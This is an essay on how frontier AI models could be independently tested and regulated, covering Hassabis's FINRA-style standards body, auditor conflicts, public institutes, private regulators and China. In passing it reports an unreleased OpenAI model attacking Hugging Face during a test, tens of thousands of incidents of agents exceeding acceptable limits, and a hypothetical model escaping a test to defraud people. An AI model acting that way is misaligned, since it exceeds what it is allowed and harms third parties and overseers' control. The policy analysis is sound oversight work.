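Developers are usually the first to learn what a new model can do, so lawmakers turn to them for definitions, and a few words in a definition can change what a rule covers. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, would let the US Department of Homeland Security order that a dangerous system be slowed down or stopped. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach involved an unreleased model and began during a test, so the bill might not have applied to it. There is no evidence that developers asked for these limits, but lawmakers who knew more about internal testing might have drafted them differently.

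Rules that developers help to write can also be too vague to break. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace in December 2026. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). No auditor could grade a company against that principle. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the definitions of "safe" and "tested" should be written only with money from outside the industry. Developers could still give advice, preferably in public so that others can see what they asked for.

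Even with a written test, an inexperienced tester may fail to draw out a model's dangerous abilities and wrongly conclude that it has none. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, on questions like those in the test. Epoch AI built its FrontierMath test with funding from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only after OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but outsiders had to trust that agreement until Epoch AI held some problems back, as it planned to do.

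Musk has suggested that developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's public models. A competitor has the skill and a motive to find faults. But it might learn trade secrets, or go easy on a rival that will soon test its model in return.

Access usually depends on a contract that the developer can refuse to renew. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI shared more sensitive information than usual, but its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. An evaluator can write an honest report under such terms, but readers cannot know what it would have written without them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy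 want developers to commit money and access together for several years, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either. This access would include models that developers use only internally.

An auditor has a financial reason to be lenient when the developer it audits can choose a different one. Suppose an auditor expects $50 million in profit from a contract, and a failing report would make it 40 percentage points more likely to lose that contract. Issuing a failing report then costs it $20 million on average. If a false pass has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to outweigh that loss. The auditor doesn't have this incentive if a public body assigns it at a fixed fee.

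In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. Smoke from a chimney is also much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

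Industry funding is less of a problem if companies cannot withhold it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but those fees are compulsory, and a plant cannot switch to another regulator.

Staffing is difficult because the people best able to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, or hope to. A strict ban on such people would leave few candidates. Kahn reports that in 2026 the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) because he had worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Higher pay, long-term careers in evaluation and a waiting period before joining a developer would probably protect independence better than a ban.

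Finally, a developer may keep the power to decide what counts as a breach. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) describes how, under the White House accord of September 2026, internal and external evaluators report to an independent committee of the company's own board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a first committee meeting by the end of January. Board members can be independent of management, but they owe their duties to the company, and the accord gives nobody else the power to overrule them.

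### Hassabis's proposal

The most detailed plan from a leading developer is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on 14 July 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He gave up that role in August and became the company's chair. He proposed that the United States create a standards body overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. He argued that the body would need substantial funding to attract good researchers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests.

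The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said that independent members should form a majority, alongside people from industry and government. He imagined winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, among them.

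The body would work as follows:

1. It sets benchmarks that define a frontier model and updates them as models improve. Any developer whose model reaches the thresholds counts as a frontier lab, whatever its country and whether or not it publishes its weights. Other models are exempt.
2. Frontier labs voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that affect national security.
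4. Developers help to design the tests at first. Later the body writes its own and keeps them secret, so that developers cannot train for them.
5. Once the process has proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass before its developer can deploy it in the United States.
6. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

Frontier labs would also face encouragement to publish technical details of their models, secure their computers, vet important staff and fund safety research.

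The plan would gradually reduce several ways in which the standard depends on developers. Secret tests would keep developers from training models to the test, and a board with a majority of independent members would limit the industry's control over the rule. But the plan sets no date for moving from voluntary to compulsory review and does not specify who would decide whether the process is effective. A developer that opposed compulsory testing could keep arguing that the science was not ready.

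The review period is also weaker than it may look. Kahn describes it as at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", which sets a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model three days before release and still comply. Like other requirements to test before release, the review might not cover a model used only inside the company.

### Where FINRA gets its powers

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and regulate their own members. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the main brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

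Since 1983 federal law has required almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join a self-regulatory association, which today means FINRA. FINRA can write rules, inspect firms, fine them and bar individuals from the business, and a firm cannot escape by resigning its membership. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its punishments. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power unsupervised.

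A voluntary AI body could not require developers to join, and no federal agency would back its decisions. Expulsion ends a broker's business, but an expelled AI developer would lose little more than a badge. Hassabis's final stage would need legal backing similar to that behind broker regulation, almost certainly including an act of Congress.

Federal agencies other than the SEC have explicit authority to supervise self-regulatory bodies, although Kahn writes that the SEC is the only one. One of them, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, offers a closer precedent for turning voluntary standards into compulsory ones. American electricity companies founded what became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation in 1968, after a large blackout, and for decades it relied on them to follow its standards voluntarily. Another blackout in 2003 cut power to about 50 million people. Congress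 responded in 2005 by allowing a self-regulator to enforce standards under the commission's supervision, and the standards became binding in 2007. The commission can reject an industry standard or order a new one on a particular subject. The change to binding standards took nearly 40 years and a second large blackout, although most of the technical standards were ready when the change came.

### FINRA's record

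FINRA has disciplined many brokers, but critics accuse it of treating its members too gently. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, while SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms in disputes with brokers, so it has some interest in finding fault, but it based its list on public records of complaints and regulatory actions.

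*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Around half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. This suggests that the system lets many repeat offenders keep working, although it does not show that a government agency would have done better. The study was possible because FINRA publishes advisers' records. An AI body that kept its findings confidential would be much harder for outsiders to assess.

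Direct government supervision has failed too. After Allen Stanford's $7 billion investment fraud collapsed in 2009, a review FINRA commissioned found that its examiners had missed several chances to investigate. The SEC's inspector general found that SEC examiners had suspected fraud since 1997, but that the agency had failed for years to act effectively.

FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public members more board seats than industry members. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's attention moves away from public priorities. They see credit-rating agencies as a closer parallel to companies paying their own evaluators. Issuers paid these agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

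### The arguments and what became of the plan

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, while Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, preferred it to direct government regulation. The practical case for the plan is that it would use the industry's money and expertise, could change its tests faster than a legislature, and might be acceptable to an administration opposed to licensing. Hassabis also argued that government needed something better than improvised orders. Axios notes that Anthropic had no established procedure to follow when it spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of the models the Commerce Department had restricted.

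Critics doubted that companies would pay for a strict regulator. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called the plan self-serving. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who now runs a safety non-profit, accepted the practical reasons for starting with voluntary rules but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the rules compulsory. Amodei preferred an agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models.

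Bengio's objection seems the most important, because the plan's protection against a lax regulator depends largely on the compulsory stage. Proposing that stage does not ensure it will happen, and events in 2026 moved away from it. The White House drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* (2026) reported that the order went no further. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), which is based on later reporting by The Information, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the order. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

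OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They had not announced a launch by early December.

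The planned authority would certify auditors, support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and define how companies should carry out their earlier promises. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some of them considered under-resourced. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing its standards.

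Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, also describes the body as modelled on FINRA. Without federal supervision or compulsory membership, it would have FINRA's industry funding but not the source of FINRA's authority. The possible scientific advisers, some of whom had not been approached, included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Either Barnes or Christiano could do the job well, but the list illustrates how few qualified people have no tie to the developers or their existing evaluators.

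### Public institutes and embedded evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute is less dependent on developers for money and staff. The British government pays for it and employs its testers, who can decide what to study and publish results that a company dislikes. But the institute has no legal right to test an unreleased model and cannot delay a release. The government also wants developers as suppliers and investors, and in 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on using AI in public services. The agreements may not have influenced any test, but a minister might hesitate to offend a company the government was trying to attract.

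A law could supply the missing right of access. The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models and information about their training before release. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026) explains that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This would protect companies from endless delay, but if the agency were understaffed, models could be approved by default.

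Embedded evaluators have better access than a public institute usually gets. They could watch a model during training and check whether it had crossed an agreed threshold, months before a pre-release test. They might also notice that staff were ignoring a warning or that a documented safeguard had never been put in place. But under both Anthropic's contract with Accenture and OpenAI's promise to follow, the developer chooses the evaluators and sets the terms.

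Accenture has a further conflict of interest because it sells its clients services built on Anthropic's models. The two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025. American accounting had a similar problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed a law in 2002 that banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. A similar ban for AI would keep many large consulting firms from auditing a developer, at least until they gave up their other work for it.

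Evaluators can be embedded in a company without working for it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors, usually two, at each American nuclear power plant. They can go almost anywhere on the site, but the government employs them and limits how long they stay at one plant so that they do not become too close to its staff. The equivalent for AI would be public employees with desks at Anthropic and OpenAI. The secrets they saw would need strong protection, and the government would have to compete with developers' salaries to hire them.

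### Who could investigate the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave, investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Neither had legal power to demand evidence. The model was unreleased and the evaluation had run on OpenAI's systems, so outside investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation to see the agents' records or examine the model. OpenAI could therefore influence what they studied, even if it didn't influence their conclusions.

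The case was unusual because the victim, Hugging Face, could keep its own records of activity on its servers, which an investigator could compare with OpenAI's account. For events that never left OpenAI's network, there are no outside records to compare. An investigator can look for gaps and contradictions in the logs OpenAI provides but cannot be sure that they are complete. A report on a single attack also cannot establish how often similar things happen in tests that outsiders haven't heard about. Fladgate, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable limits. Outsiders can study only a small share of these, and so far the companies have largely chosen which ones.

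The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aircraft accidents independently of the aviation regulator, can subpoena records and take charge of wreckage. It invites the manufacturer and airline to contribute technical experts, because they know the aircraft best, but excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the analysis itself. It cannot punish anyone. An AI investigation board with the same powers could use a developer's knowledge without the developer's permission.

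### Private regulators and compulsory audits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes instead that several private regulators compete under government supervision. A government commission would license organisations with technical credibility and proven independence from industry, and each would publish its own standards. A developer could choose a regulator, undergo a yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, victims could not sue it for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The regulator could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke its rules, and the commission could withdraw the licence of a regulator that ignored violations.

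Ball thinks competition would keep costs down and encourage better ways of testing, including using AI to monitor AI. The standards would apply to whole companies instead of single models, so they could cover internal systems. The protection from lawsuits would not extend to a developer's own accidents. For example, Ball thinks OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escapes from a test and defrauds people online.

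Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, just as issuers of securities could shop around for a favourable credit rating. Ball relies on the licensing commission to prevent this, so the commission would need enough expertise to recognise a weak standard.

Because the system is voluntary, the reward also limits how strict a regulator can be. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits over misuse to cost it $30 million a year. It will accept standards that cost up to that amount, but beyond it would rather face the lawsuits. If courts rarely hold developers responsible and the expected cost is only $5 million, private regulators can require much less. Developers might pay more for the reputation a certificate brings, but then they would also prefer a regulator whose certificate was easy to earn.

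Compulsory audits avoid this limit because a developer cannot opt out. Illinois's SB 315 requires them for frontier developers. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would make auditors enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. The two kinds of law work better together, because the first creates demand for audits and the second helps keep auditors honest.

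Neither guarantees independence if developers still choose and pay their auditors. If an audit checks only whether a company followed its own safety policy, the company has in effect written the rule. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful because it is harder to understand why they act as they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

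State laws may not last either. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas that include outside audits. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, described a revised version that would preserve stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no text had appeared by the end of the month.

### China's inspectors

Chinese regulators depend less on developers for access than the British institute does, because they have a legal right to inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. The state also pays the officials and decides whether the rules have been breached. Companies still have some influence over the rules because they take part in the working groups of the standards committee TC260.

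China's system gives no outsider a continuing role during development. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the main difference from Amodei's proposal was who gets access and when. Under that proposal, an embedded evaluator could follow a model from the start of training. Chinese officials could look beyond services offered to the public if they wished, but people outside the government would have no independent account of what they found.

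The table compares the six arrangements. Some entries simplify proposals that leave details open.

| | Who writes the rule | Access to models | Who pays the assessors | Who decides on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hassabis's body** | The body, with early help from developers | Voluntary, later a condition of US deployment | Mostly developers | The body, under federal oversight |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | No binding rule | Voluntary | British government | Nobody |
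| **Embedded evaluators** | Mostly the developer so far | Employee-level, by contract | The developer | The developer |
| **Ball's private regulators** | Competing licensed bodies | A condition of certification | Probably developers, through fees | The private regulator, supervised by government |
| **Compulsory audits** | Legislature, or the developer's own policy | Required by law | Usually the developer | A public agency or court |
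| **Chinese regulators** | The state, with industry advice | Required by law for public services | The state | The state |

### Independence from developers without independence from their government

The last row raises a problem for any international standard. The arrangements that make assessors most independent of developers do so by giving power to a government, which may want its own developers to beat foreign ones. An American regulator with public money, compulsory access and the power to block models could be entirely independent of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and still be used to advance American policy.

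Under the June 2026 American executive order, the director of the NSA has the final say on which models are covered, and a classified process measures their cyber capabilities (Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026)). Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed report on how a model attacks networks could help attackers. But a Chinese official has no reason to trust a secret verdict from an American intelligence agency, and even an ally might wonder whether the agency had passed a model because the agency wanted to use it.

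Kahn suggests that strict American tests could become a global standard in practice, much as many countries' drug regulators rely on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. He adds that the tests would not cover a model that another government built for its own military. Other countries also rely on a national regulator only as long as they believe it is independent.

Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration had long delegated much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft to selected Boeing employees, partly because the company had more engineers with the necessary knowledge. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the employees in this role who responded reported possible undue pressure. The two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the European Union and many other countries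 followed before the United States did. European regulators, who had relied heavily on American certification, then insisted on examining the aircraft themselves before they let it fly again.

Foreign regulators could do this because they had their own engineers and could demand information from Boeing as a condition of flying in their airspace. An AI standard would need the same capacity in more than one country. Suppose a home government's institute passes 30% of dangerous models, perhaps because of political pressure, and a foreign institute also passes 30%, for different reasons. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of dangerous models will pass both. If both rely on the same incomplete information from the developer, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second test will catch far fewer of the models the first one missed.

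Several governments can share access to AI models without creating a new world regulator. Canada, France and four other countries signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, also signed, agreeing to allow some independent testing and give early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how the commitments would be enforced. A second government could make its own test a condition of sale, as the EU's law partly allows. The verdict would then depend less on the United States, provided the developer wanted the market enough to open its model to foreign testers and the US government did not forbid it.
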